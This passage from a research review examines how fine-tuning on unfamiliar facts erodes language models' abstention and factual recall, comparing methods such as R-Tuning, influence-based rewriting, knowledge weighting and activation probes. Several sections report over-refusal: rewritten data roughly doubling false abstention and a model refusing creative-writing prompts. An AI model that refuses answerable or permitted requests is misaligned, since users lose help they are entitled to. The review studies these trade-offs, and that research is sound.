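| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an associative memory, which links a representation of each place, *k*, to an output direction for its country, *u*. Suppose the model takes one small training step on a new place with country *a*. The score of any country *y* for a stored place then changes by approximately

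*η* ⟨*u*ᵧ, *u*ₐ − *ū*⟩ ⟨*k*_new, *k*_stored⟩,

where *η* is the learning rate, *ū* is the average output direction under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets are inner products, which measure overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names have similar representations. If this happens often enough, Greece overtakes Italy and the model gets Milan wrong. A code has much less overlap with Milan, so learning its country does little damage. The researchers say that this account predicts which names will cause more forgetting, but not how much.

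These results are hard to explain if forgetting depends only on how many unfamiliar questions the model learns to answer. But they don't rule out that the model is also learning to guess. A model could easily learn to name a country whenever it sees a code beginning "Loc_" without changing how it treats ordinary names. The test also covered only real places whose countries the model had known well. A habit of guessing would show up more clearly on obscure places, where the model could either guess or abstain.

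The relabelling result fits both explanations, because changing a target to "I don't know" removes both an example of guessing and a new fact that could interfere with old ones. Interference is probably the better explanation for why models forget facts they knew well, because it predicted the order of the four kinds of name. But it doesn't explain why Gekhman and colleagues' model answered every question it didn't know the answer to. The lack of "I don't know" targets explains that more naturally.

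The explanations also suggest different remedies. If the problem is interference, a developer can protect stored facts without adding abstention examples. For instance, Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 with self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from its earlier outputs. But a model that retains all its stored facts may still guess when those facts don't contain the answer to a question.

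Ordinary instruction data may do less damage than these controlled datasets. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, its accuracy on known facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% and then fell to 79.5%. The final accuracy was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below the starting value, and the test had only 229 questions.

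### Which facts suffer

How unknown facts are distributed in a dataset may matter more than their overall share. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on written biographies of 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions. The baseline model's questions covered only those 2,000 people. For each of four other models, all the questions of one type, such as those about birth years, were about the other 1,000 people.

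| Type trained on unknown people | Accuracy on that type, baseline | Accuracy on that type, unknown people |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

All the test questions were about people the model had learned about, and its accuracy fell by more than half on average after three passes. Accuracy on the other three types never fell by more than 3.2 points. On a set of real-world questions, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. Experiments with real facts from EntityQuestions showed the same pattern.

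Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown people within one type of question. When the rest of the questions were about known people, accuracy fell slowly until unknown people made up the majority. When the researchers removed the questions about known people, even a small number of unknown people severely reduced accuracy. Some of this drop may come from losing the known examples, which teach the model how to retrieve that type of fact, rather than from the unknown people themselves. Either way, a specialist dataset could be mostly familiar to the model and still do harm if one category, such as the company's own product codes, is entirely new.

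The harm also spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and tested it on variants about known people.

| Test question compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
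| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

The damage was much greater when the question asked whether the birth year is even, which reverses the meaning but changes only one word, than when the original question was rephrased. This result fits both explanations of the damage, since either a habit of guessing or interference could be tied to particular wording. It also suggests that testing a fine-tuned model only on questions worded differently from its training data would miss most of the damage.

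Researchers disagree about what changes inside the model. Dang and colleagues found that after training on unknown people, the model paid less attention to the person's name when answering. (Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one.) Ending the training with known facts, which made up 20% of the data, restored much of this attention and brought accuracy close to the baseline. *PRISM* (2026) cites 2024 work by Ghosal and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can suppress cues about the particular subject, so the model gives a generic, plausible answer even if it has stored the right one.

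Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small 44-million-parameter model on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. The researchers reproduced the forgetting that fine-tuning caused in a simple network with no attention, so they concluded that the damage is mainly in the feed-forward layers, where language models are thought to store facts. The two groups used very different models, and both kinds of change may occur.

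Zucchet and colleagues also found that knowledge of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. This suggests that early stopping would not help much, although a tiny model trained only on biographies may forget unusually easily.

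Their model was overconfident even before fine-tuning. The best prediction for a person the model has never seen gives each university or birthplace a probability equal to its frequency in the population, which is the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues describe. But as soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it made confident, wrong predictions about people it had not seen. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen, so it had some information it could have used to abstain.

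### Measuring abstention as well as errors

Most of these experiments measure errors in models that always answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, but the model answered 100% of the questions both times. A model that forgets a fact and then gets it wrong is less accurate, but not necessarily less willing to abstain.

Another limitation is that Gekhman et al. and Dang et al. used base models, which had not been trained to abstain. Their studies therefore provide little evidence about whether fine-tuning on data in which every question is answered removes abstention.

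Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did count refusals, though they too started from base models. They took 3,468 prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, and split each response into individual claims. They then asked the base version of Qwen 3 4B five questions about each factual claim, repeating each question once. A claim counted as known if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. 79% of the factual claims met this test. Another language model then rewrote each response without its unknown claims, or replaced the response with a refusal if too little was left.

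In their most informative experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only which factual claims stayed in the answers. All three datasets had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims, share of factual claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims |
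|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The number of refusals fell from 214 to 13 when the model didn't know half the factual claims in the answers, even though the training data still contained all 302 refusals. The default-response formula would suggest this result, because the model was now trained both to refuse and to answer when it lacked the knowledge. Adding "I don't know" examples to a specialist dataset may therefore do little if the rest of the dataset teaches the model to state things it doesn't know. The comparison is imperfect because the answers also got shorter, from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6, and the researchers tested only one model and one dataset.

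Becker and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on their rewritten data, using three balanced sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The sets were FalseQA, NEC, which contains questions about made-up concepts, and RefuNQ, which replaces nouns in real questions with made-up ones. They report precision and recall, from which one can calculate false abstention.

| Test set | Abstention recall, ordinary data | Abstention recall, rewritten data | False abstention, ordinary data | False abstention, rewritten data |
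|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.6% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| NEC | 43.9% | 66.3% | 11.7% | 26.6% |
| RefuNQ | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24.2% | 47.3% |

The rewritten data raised abstention recall on all three sets, but it also roughly doubled false abstention. The refusal difference improved by 5 to 8 points on NEC and RefuNQ and got slightly worse on FalseQA, so much of the gain came from refusing more often in general. The rewriting both removed unknown claims and added refusals, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing, where not knowing a fact is rarely a good reason to decline.

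## Experiments that change the labels on unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues tested the default-response formula directly by changing the labels on the unfamiliar examples and keeping the other training details the same. They fine-tuned the base Llama 2 7B model on TriviaQA, which contains short trivia questions, and on MMLU, which contains four-option exam questions.

To find out which questions were unfamiliar, they gave the base model a few solved examples followed by each question. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For MMLU, they counted it as unfamiliar if the negative log-likelihood of the correct option was above 0.36, which means the model gave that option a probability below about 70%. A trivia question that Llama 2 got right on 5 of 12 tries still counted as unfamiliar, whereas Gekhman and colleagues'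 Unknown grade required every answer to be wrong.

### Three sets of targets for TriviaQA

| Training targets | Responses as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers for every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | "I don't know" at about the same rate throughout |

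"I don't know" appeared as often in the random labels as in the matched labels, but the model trained on random labels no longer abstained according to its knowledge. This rules out the simple explanation that a model abstains because its training data contains the phrase often enough.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar. In the ideal case, a model trained with "I don't know" on exactly those 400 abstains on all the unfamiliar questions and none of the familiar ones. If the 400 labels are placed at random, it abstains on 40% of both groups, so its refusal difference is zero. Both datasets contain 400 abstention examples, so a developer who only counted them couldn't tell the datasets apart. The same problem could arise if the labels came from a different model, as Goldberg warned, because they would fit that model's knowledge rather than the trained model's.

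The MMLU experiment had no abstention option, but it shows more precisely where the default response comes from. In one dataset, the targets were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions and split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar ones. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C, whatever the right answer was. The model had learned this default from the unfamiliar examples rather than from the dataset as a whole, where B and C made up only 75% of the targets because half the examples were familiar.

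Kang and colleagues got similar results with reinforcement learning. The model abstained on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −3, but it guessed when both scored −3. For TriviaQA, both runs started from a model already trained to say "I don't know" 40% of the time, so the second reward seems to have removed abstention, although the model had only just learned it.

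The same thing happens in reward models, which grade responses during reinforcement learning. A reward model rated unfamiliar responses as correct if all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct, and as incorrect if they were all incorrect. A reward model that scores unfamiliar claims too highly can teach another model to make up facts. For short biographies, training with a reward model built on GPT-3.5's responses raised the share of true facts from 47% to 53%. Training with one built on Llama 2's own responses, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics, raised it to 64%.

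### Rewriting the examples most closely tied to abstention

If answers to unfamiliar questions teach a model to guess, deleting the worst examples might reduce the guessing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this, using influence functions to choose the examples.

An influence function estimates how some property of a trained model, *f*, would change if one training example, *z*, counted slightly more in the loss:

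*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on that example, and training on the example moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction. *H* is the curvature of the total loss, which determines how far the parameters move. Multiplying by ∇*f* gives the resulting change in *f*. This calculation scores every example without retraining the model thousands of times.

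For *f*, the researchers used the average log-probability the model gave to abstaining responses on 300 questions, most of which had a false premise or no known answer. They scored 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, a general instruction dataset, and selected the 1,600 with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, each 2.5% of the data. In one high-scoring example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the target response is a refusal because she is fictional. In a low-scoring one, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the target response is a confident comparison.

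The researchers then retrained each base model with one change to a selected group of training examples. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight in the loss, or replaced the responses with stock statements of either uncertainty or compliance. As a comparison, they made the same changes to random examples. They tested the models on 1,800 questions from *AbstentionBench*.

| Model | Abstention recall, original data | 1,600 random responses rewritten to abstain | 1,600 highest-scoring rewritten | 1,600 lowest-scoring rewritten |
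|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The better of the two selected groups raised recall by 14 to 21 points, compared with 0 to 5 points for random examples, so the choice of questions to label with abstentions mattered here too. Rewriting in the other direction lowered recall in all four models, but the replacement responses were phrases such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request". These don't answer anything, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of ordinary answers.

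Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. When Luo and colleagues varied the number of examples from 800 to 3,200, rewriting generally had a larger effect with more examples, while the effects of deletion and extra weight showed no consistent trend.

The default-response formula suggests why deleting answered unfamiliar questions has so little effect. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 unfamiliar questions, 300 of them with "I don't know" as the target. Deleting 1,600 of the answered questions raises the share of "I don't know" targets from 3% to only 3.6%, and the 8,100 answered questions that remain still train the model to answer. Changing the targets of those 1,600 questions to "I don't know" instead raises the share to 19%.

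A model's failure to abstain is therefore more likely due to the lack of abstention examples across the dataset than to individual answer-always items, and a developer can't fix that lack by removing a few bad items. Rewriting the selected examples worked much better than rewriting random ones, which suggests that inaccurate influence scores weren't the only reason deletion failed. One limitation is that Tülu 3 already contains some abstentions, as the Alice example shows, so the study didn't start from a purely answer-always dataset.

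Rewriting the lowest-scoring examples also reduced the precision of OLMo2-7B's abstentions from 77% to 68%. Combined with the reported accuracy, this implies that false abstention rose from roughly 11% to 24%, so the refusal difference improved by only 3 or 4 points. The gains were mostly on questions with false premises or no known answer, the two kinds used to compute the scores. On questions with missing context, such as a dose that depends on a dog's weight, rewriting the selected examples often helped less than rewriting random ones.

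### Labelling questions by what the model knows

*R-Tuning* introduced a way to fit abstention labels to a particular model. It runs the model once on each training question and compares the response with the reference answer. In the main version, every target gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Another version decides which questions to mark without using reference answers. It samples ten responses to each question and marks as unsure the half whose responses vary most. This version separated right from wrong answers better than the main version in 8 of 12 comparisons.

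After this training, LLaMA-7B refused 97% of the FalseQA questions it was tested on, but all of them were unanswerable, so the result doesn't show how often the model abstained unnecessarily. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that labelling questions only by whether the model's initial response was correct leads to excessive refusal.

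*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) measured the problem and tried to reduce it with knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. The researchers sampled five responses to each question, with different solved examples in the prompt each time, and had another language model judge them. The question's knowledge score, *s*, was the share judged correct. They weighted each example in the loss by (5*s* + 1)/6, so a question the model always got right counted six times as much as one it never got right. If all five responses were wrong, they added a special "I don't know" marker after the correct answer.

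The researchers trained Llama 3.2-3B in this way and compared it with their own version of R-Tuning, which used the same marker. HaluEval tests general knowledge, MedQA tests medicine, and SciQ tests science.

| Test set | Wrong answers marked, R-Tuning | Correct answers marked, R-Tuning | Wrong answers marked, knowledge-weighted | Correct answers marked, knowledge-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
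| HaluEval | 89.5% | 50.2% | 56.1% | 11.4% |
| MedQA | 89.6% | 75.3% | 51.1% | 21.6% |
| SciQ | 73.7% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 3.7% |

R-Tuning put the marker on three-quarters of the model's correct medical answers. Knowledge weighting reduced this to 22%, but left about half of the wrong medical answers unmarked. The gap between the marking rates for correct and wrong answers widened on HaluEval and MedQA and narrowed on SciQ, so knowledge weighting partly just makes the model more likely to answer without the marker. When the researchers kept the five-sample labels but weighted all examples equally, the model marked 42% of its correct medical answers, so the better labels and the weighting both seem to have helped.

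This isn't strictly abstention, because the model still gives an answer. A user who sees the wrong dose followed by "I don't know" may still use it. With the marker after the answer, the model answered 18.5% of all MedQA questions correctly, close to the 20.4% from ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers made the marker replace the answer, this fell to 7.5%, a large drop for a model that knew little medicine to begin with.

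Knowledge labels also worked poorly for some unanswerable questions. On SelfAware, the knowledge-weighted model marked 42% of its responses to answerable questions but only 16% of those to unanswerable ones. R-Tuning also marked more responses to answerable questions (87%) than to unanswerable ones (78%). Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions ask for opinions or speculation about familiar subjects, so a model trained to detect obscure facts is probably less likely to mark its responses to them. Labelling unfamiliar questions "I don't know" is therefore not a reliable substitute for including unanswerable ones.

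### Using the model's internal state

Whether a model's response is correct is an unreliable sign of what it knows, because the model may guess correctly or make a formatting mistake. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to get more reliable labels from the model's internal activations. They took 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether the model would answer correctly. A question's distance from the probe's boundary between known and unknown questions indicates how clearly it belongs to either group. On the 10% of questions nearest the boundary, the probe did little better than chance.

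The researchers applied the probe to the remaining training questions and kept only the quarter farthest from the boundary. The target was the correct answer for questions on the known side and "I don't know" for the rest. They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their main score combines F1 for answering known questions with F1 for abstaining on unknown ones. On TriviaQA, Llama scored 77.1, compared with 74.4 with R-Tuning, and Qwen scored 77.6, compared with 75.0.

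A simpler method produced part of this gain. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and kept only questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong, Qwen scored 76.2. Dropping ambiguous questions seems to help even without access to a model's activations.

The loss of answers is clearest in a test where the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as in many document-search products. An and colleagues tried probes on the activations at the end of either the question or the model's answer. The abstention column below is the remainder after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

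| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted only to answer | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| Question probe, all questions | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% |
| Question probe, clearest quarter | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% |
| Answer probe, all questions | 54.8% | 11.9% | 33.3% |
| Answer probe, clearest quarter | 55.8% | 9.2% | 35.0% |

All five methods cut wrong answers by more than half, but they differed greatly in how many correct answers they lost. The answer probe with the clearest quarter had the best score on the researchers' combined measure. A developer who considers a wrong answer as bad as a correct one is good would prefer the question probe with all questions, which lost only 4 points of correct answers. Keeping only the clearest cases with the question probe lost another 16 points of correct answers and avoided just 4 more points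 of wrong ones.

### How far the results reach

All these methods depend on an estimate of what the model knows, and that estimate varies with how answers are checked. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, one person checked 500 responses on each of two datasets. Exact matching agreed with that person's judgement on 63% of responses in one dataset and 71% in the other, while the language-model judge agreed on 93% and 94%. Exact matching marked all five of Llama 3.2-3B's responses wrong on 40% of SciQ questions, compared with 14% for the language-model judge. A developer who used exact matching would therefore label almost three times as many questions "I don't know", including many the model could answer.

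Abstention learned in this way may also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The model may have learned to treat the instruction as the signal to consider abstaining. An and colleagues invited abstention in their test prompts and included three examples of it, so their models might abstain less often in ordinary use. Developers should test a model with the prompts its users will send.

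None of the models in these studies had more than 13 billion parameters. Larger models know more, so fewer questions in the same dataset would be unfamiliar to them, and they may also be better at recognising those questions. *R-Tuning* found that its method's advantage over ordinary tuning grew with model size between 3 and 13 billion parameters, but that range is narrow and the models are old.

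Most of the experiments also used questions with short answers, where one label can cover the whole response. A long answer usually mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Becker and colleagues compared several ways of handling such mixed answers with Qwen 3 4B, using the same 500 biography requests as before.

| Training responses | Biographies refused | Claims supported by evidence |
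|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 36.0% |
| Written by the base model itself | 6 | 34.0% |
| Low-confidence claims removed | 3 | 45.1% |
| Claims the model couldn't recall removed, with refusals where too little was left | 252 | 56.2% |

Removing low-confidence claims made the biographies more accurate, but the model still almost never refused to write one. This fits the theory that taking unfamiliar facts out of the training targets reduces guessing without teaching abstention. Having the base model write its own training responses didn't help, probably because those responses also contained made-up facts. Training on data with refusals made the model abstain far more often, almost always for people about whom the ordinarily trained model had made things up. But the total number of supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561.

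## Before-and-after tests: does ordinary fine-tuning remove abstention a model already had?

Most of the experiments so far started from base models, which seldom abstain for good reason, so fine-tuning had little warranted abstention to remove. Developers of specialist models usually start from an instruct model, and much of its abstention may come from a late stage of its training. Becker and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of training. The version that had only been through SFT refused 9 of 500 requests for biographies. The next version, which had also been trained on pairs of better and worse responses, refused 200. Fine-tuning on specialist data comes after these stages and could remove the abstention they added.

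Two groups tested this, and both report that instruct models became less willing to abstain after fine-tuning. However, they used very different data, found different amounts of remaining abstention, and disagree about what the models had lost.

### Training on facts the original models declined to give

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Make It Up*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three answer-always datasets, all containing facts that neither model could have known. PISTOL has 400 questions about 20 invented contracts between companies with names such as Wnzatj SAS. TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. RWD covers real news from after the models' training data ended, such as whom Steve Witkoff met in Moscow on April 11, 2025.

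The test was a separate set of 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of a sport called "ftszeqohwq". The researchers checked beforehand that the original models abstained on these questions, but don't give a percentage.

For a revised version of the paper in April 2026, the researchers recruited 20 people to judge the responses. A response scored 1 if it clearly admitted to not knowing and also referred to what the question was about, and 0 otherwise. After full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's parameters, the average score was 0 with each of the three datasets. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, gave almost no protection, with average scores between 0 and 0.15.

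Under the strict scoring rule, the judges would probably have given a bare "Unknown" 0, because it admits to not knowing but doesn't refer to the question. A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a model never abstained, but the published examples show fine-tuned models making things up. Asked about the warranty period in a contract it had never seen, the original Llama model replied that it had no access to the contract and that the company names looked made up. After full fine-tuning on other PISTOL contracts, it replied "5." Asked when one of TOFU's invented authors discovered his inclination towards writing, the version tuned with LoRA replied "1983."

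An automatic measure in the first version of the paper gave a similar result. It scored each response by the cosine similarity between its sentence embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) and those of typical admissions of ignorance. A perfect admission scored about 0.65, and anything below 0.5 usually meant that the model had answered. All eight scores after full fine-tuning were between 0.29 and 0.47. Half of them came from testing a model on the dataset it hadn't trained on, so a model tuned on contracts also made up facts about authors.

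These datasets are an extreme case of the slope argument from the theory section. In the published examples, the original model declined to answer questions from the training data. When asked for the address of Wnzatj SAS, a company named in one of the contracts, it replied that the company appeared to be fictional, but the training target was "941 Tncnje Way". If the model would have declined almost every training question, the slope was close to its maximum of 1, and training discouraged abstention about as strongly as possible.

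The models also learned the new facts almost perfectly, and Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts do the most harm at that point. Two of the three datasets taught the models that questions about invented names have answers, an assumption they had to doubt in order to abstain on the test questions. The invented names can't be the whole explanation, because training on real news had the same effect.

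### Training on general-knowledge and medical questions

The other test used data closer to what a developer might use. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts, and on the medical exam questions in MedMCQA. They also used two other question sets and four other instruct models.

A graph in the paper shows the model's score on FalseQA dropping substantially as it trains on HotpotQA. The main results table begins with the fine-tuned model, so it shows how much abstention remained on five benchmarks but not how much the model had lost.

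| Test set | F1 after HotpotQA | Refusal difference after HotpotQA | F1 after MedMCQA | Refusal difference after MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5 | +23.3 | 58.5 | +28.6 |
| NEC | 35.5 | +13.8 | 45.1 | +20.6 |
| RefuNQ | 32.4 | +17.1 | 52.4 | +29.6 |
| KUQ | 68.5 | +50.1 | 67.5 | +48.1 |
| SelfAware | 67.0 | +51.1 | 62.7 | +45.9 |

The original scores can't be worked out from the paper's headline result that the researchers' repair method ["recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty"]. On these five benchmarks, the repair raised the average F1 from 52.0 to 72.8 after fine-tuning on HotpotQA and from 57.2 to 73.0 after fine-tuning on MedMCQA. If those gains were 33.25% of what the model had lost, its original average would have been about 115 in one case and 105 in the other, but F1 can't exceed 100. The headline figure is more likely to be the gain as a percentage of the fine-tuned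 model's score. That percentage averages 34% across these two datasets, and calculating it doesn't involve the original model's scores.

The scores show that a good deal of abstention survived. FalseQA, NEC and RefuNQ pair answerable questions with unanswerable ones, so one can calculate refusal rates from the scores, as in the first section.

| Test set | Abstention recall after HotpotQA | False abstention after HotpotQA | Abstention recall after MedMCQA | False abstention after MedMCQA |
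|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50% | 26% | 50% | 22% |
| NEC | 24% | 10% | 33% | 12% |
| RefuNQ | 20% | 3% | 39% | 9% |

A model that still declines half of all questions with false premises is very different from one that tells users the warranty period in a contract it has never seen. One possible explanation, based on the slope argument, is that Llama-3.1 would probably have tried to answer most of the HotpotQA questions anyway, so fewer of them taught it to answer where it used to abstain. But the two studies used different models, test questions and ways of detecting abstention, so this comparison is only suggestive.

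Fine-tuning on HotpotQA left much less abstention on RefuNQ than fine-tuning on MedMCQA did. Apart from their made-up nouns, RefuNQ's questions look much more like HotpotQA's than like MedMCQA's medical exam questions. Dang and colleagues found that the harm from unknown facts spreads mainly between questions with similar wording, and lost abstention may spread the same way. The two datasets left similar amounts of abstention on KUQ and SelfAware, which include many questions that nobody knows the answer to.

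Shi and colleagues report oddly low accuracy on MedMCQA itself. The fine-tuned model got only 10.30% of the medical questions right, and the repair methods they compared left it between 9.49% and 10.35%. MedMCQA questions have four options, so random guessing should score about 25%, and chance can't account for such a large gap on a test of any reasonable size. The paper gives no explanation for the low score.

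The researchers may have removed the options and asked the model to write out the answer. If so, 10% is believable for a model of this size, and most of the training questions were probably unfamiliar to it. Or the scoring program may have rejected correct answers that were in the wrong format. The abstention results come from other test sets, so they don't depend on which explanation is right. But the MedMCQA accuracy figures are poor evidence that a repair preserves medical skill, because they may barely measure that skill.

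### Does the fine-tuned model still recognise unanswerable questions?

Shi and colleagues divide honesty into self-knowledge, which is recognising what one does and doesn't know, and self-expression, which is saying so. They argue that fine-tuning damages only self-expression. As part of their evidence, they trained the HotpotQA-tuned model further on data with "I don't know" targets, built with the *R-Tuning* method, and its FalseQA score rose sharply within 60 steps. They reason that such brief training could hardly have rebuilt the model's self-knowledge, so it must have been there all along.

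However, a model can learn in a few training steps to say "I don't know" more often whatever the question, and the results in the paper's main table suggest that this is much of what happened. The extra training raised F1 on FalseQA from 56.5 to 68.6, but the refusal difference fell from +23.3 to +20.9. These scores imply that the model went from refusing 50% of unanswerable questions and 26% of answerable ones to refusing about 86% and 65%. For the model tuned on MedMCQA, the same training raised the average F1 over the five benchmarks from 57.2 to 67.0 but cut the average refusal difference from +34.6 to +23.7.

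A model that takes images as well as text can refuse far more often when its prompt changes, even if the images and questions stay the same. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three such models 900 questions that the accompanying image could not answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 34.7% of them. It refused 65.0% with an instruction before the question to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence, and 79.9% when the same instruction came after the question.

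Post-training had an even larger effect. Supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate of a smaller model, InternVL3-2B, from 13.9% to 87.7%, but in one of the two test conditions about 31% of its responses combined a refusal with an attempt to answer. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a higher refusal rate isn't enough to show that a model recognises missing evidence. By the same reasoning, a model that refuses less often after fine-tuning may still recognise when evidence is missing. These results support Shi and colleagues' distinction between knowing and saying, but weaken the argument from quick recovery.

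Their better evidence comes from linear probes, the simple classifiers of internal activations that An and colleagues also used. Each layer of the HotpotQA-tuned model had its own probe, and every probe did well at telling FalseQA's unanswerable questions from its answerable ones. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

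A probe trained on the fine-tuned model shows only that the information is in its activations, possibly in a form the model never uses. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the original model and applied them, unchanged, to the fine-tuned one. These probes still worked well, so the direction that separated the two kinds of question before fine-tuning also separated them afterwards.

It is less clear what the probes detect. The unanswerable questions in FalseQA are based on relationships that don't exist, so a probe could score well by detecting odd combinations of ideas. That would help spot false premises, but it wouldn't show whether a model can tell if it has stored a particular person's birthplace. Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a model forget facts, and a probe trained on false premises wouldn't reveal whether the model can detect that loss.

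### Drift in the activations

Shen and colleagues also looked at activations and came to a more pessimistic conclusion. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the activations for the 187 questions about imaginary things varied most, then plotted the activations for other questions along those directions. In the original Llama model, questions about well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, were clearly separate from questions about PISTOL contracts and TOFU authors. After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, all three groups overlapped. The PISTOL questions should have moved, because the model now knew their answers, but the TOFU questions moved too, although the model had learned nothing about those authors.

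This result and the probe results can both be right, even though one group found that questions a model should answer and questions it should decline remain separable and the other found that they don't. A plot can show only two or three of the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations. Suppose the questions about imaginary things are spread widely from left to right but are all at the same height, and well-known facts are slightly higher up. PCA would pick the left-to-right direction, because the questions vary most along it, and ignore height. The groups could then overlap completely in the plot, even though a probe that used height would separate them perfectly.

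AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are or which side of a threshold they fall on. For example, a model might abstain whenever an internal score is above 0, with unanswerable questions scoring +2 and answerable ones −2. If fine-tuning shrinks all the scores to a tenth of their size and then lowers them by 3, unanswerable questions score −2.8 and answerable ones −3.2. The model now never abstains, and the two groups would be hard to tell apart on a plot. But a probe would still rank every unanswerable question above every answerable one, so its AUROC would be 1.

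Shen and colleagues' main plots use activations from the last layer at the last token of the question, which determine the first word of the response. The original model began its replies to unknown questions with phrases such as "I apologize", whereas the fine-tuned model went straight to an answer for every kind of question. If a model starts all its responses in the same way, these activations should become more alike, even if its earlier layers still distinguish known from unknown questions. The overlap might therefore reflect a loss of the model's ability to express that it doesn't know an answer.

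The two findings are compatible but don't confirm each other. One concerns false premises in a model tuned on HotpotQA that still abstained fairly often, while the other concerns unknown people and companies in a model that had memorised invented contracts and almost never abstained. To test whether self-knowledge survives even when a model almost never abstains, one could train a probe on the original Llama model to separate known facts from TOFU questions, then apply it to the PISTOL-tuned model.

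Shen and colleagues explain the loss by activation drift, meaning that fine-tuning moves the model's activations away from the region where it used to express ignorance. They derive a limit on how far one training step can move them:

‖*R*(*θ*′) − *R*(*θ*)‖ ≤ *ηC*‖*M*∇*L*‖ ≤ *ηC*‖∇*L*‖

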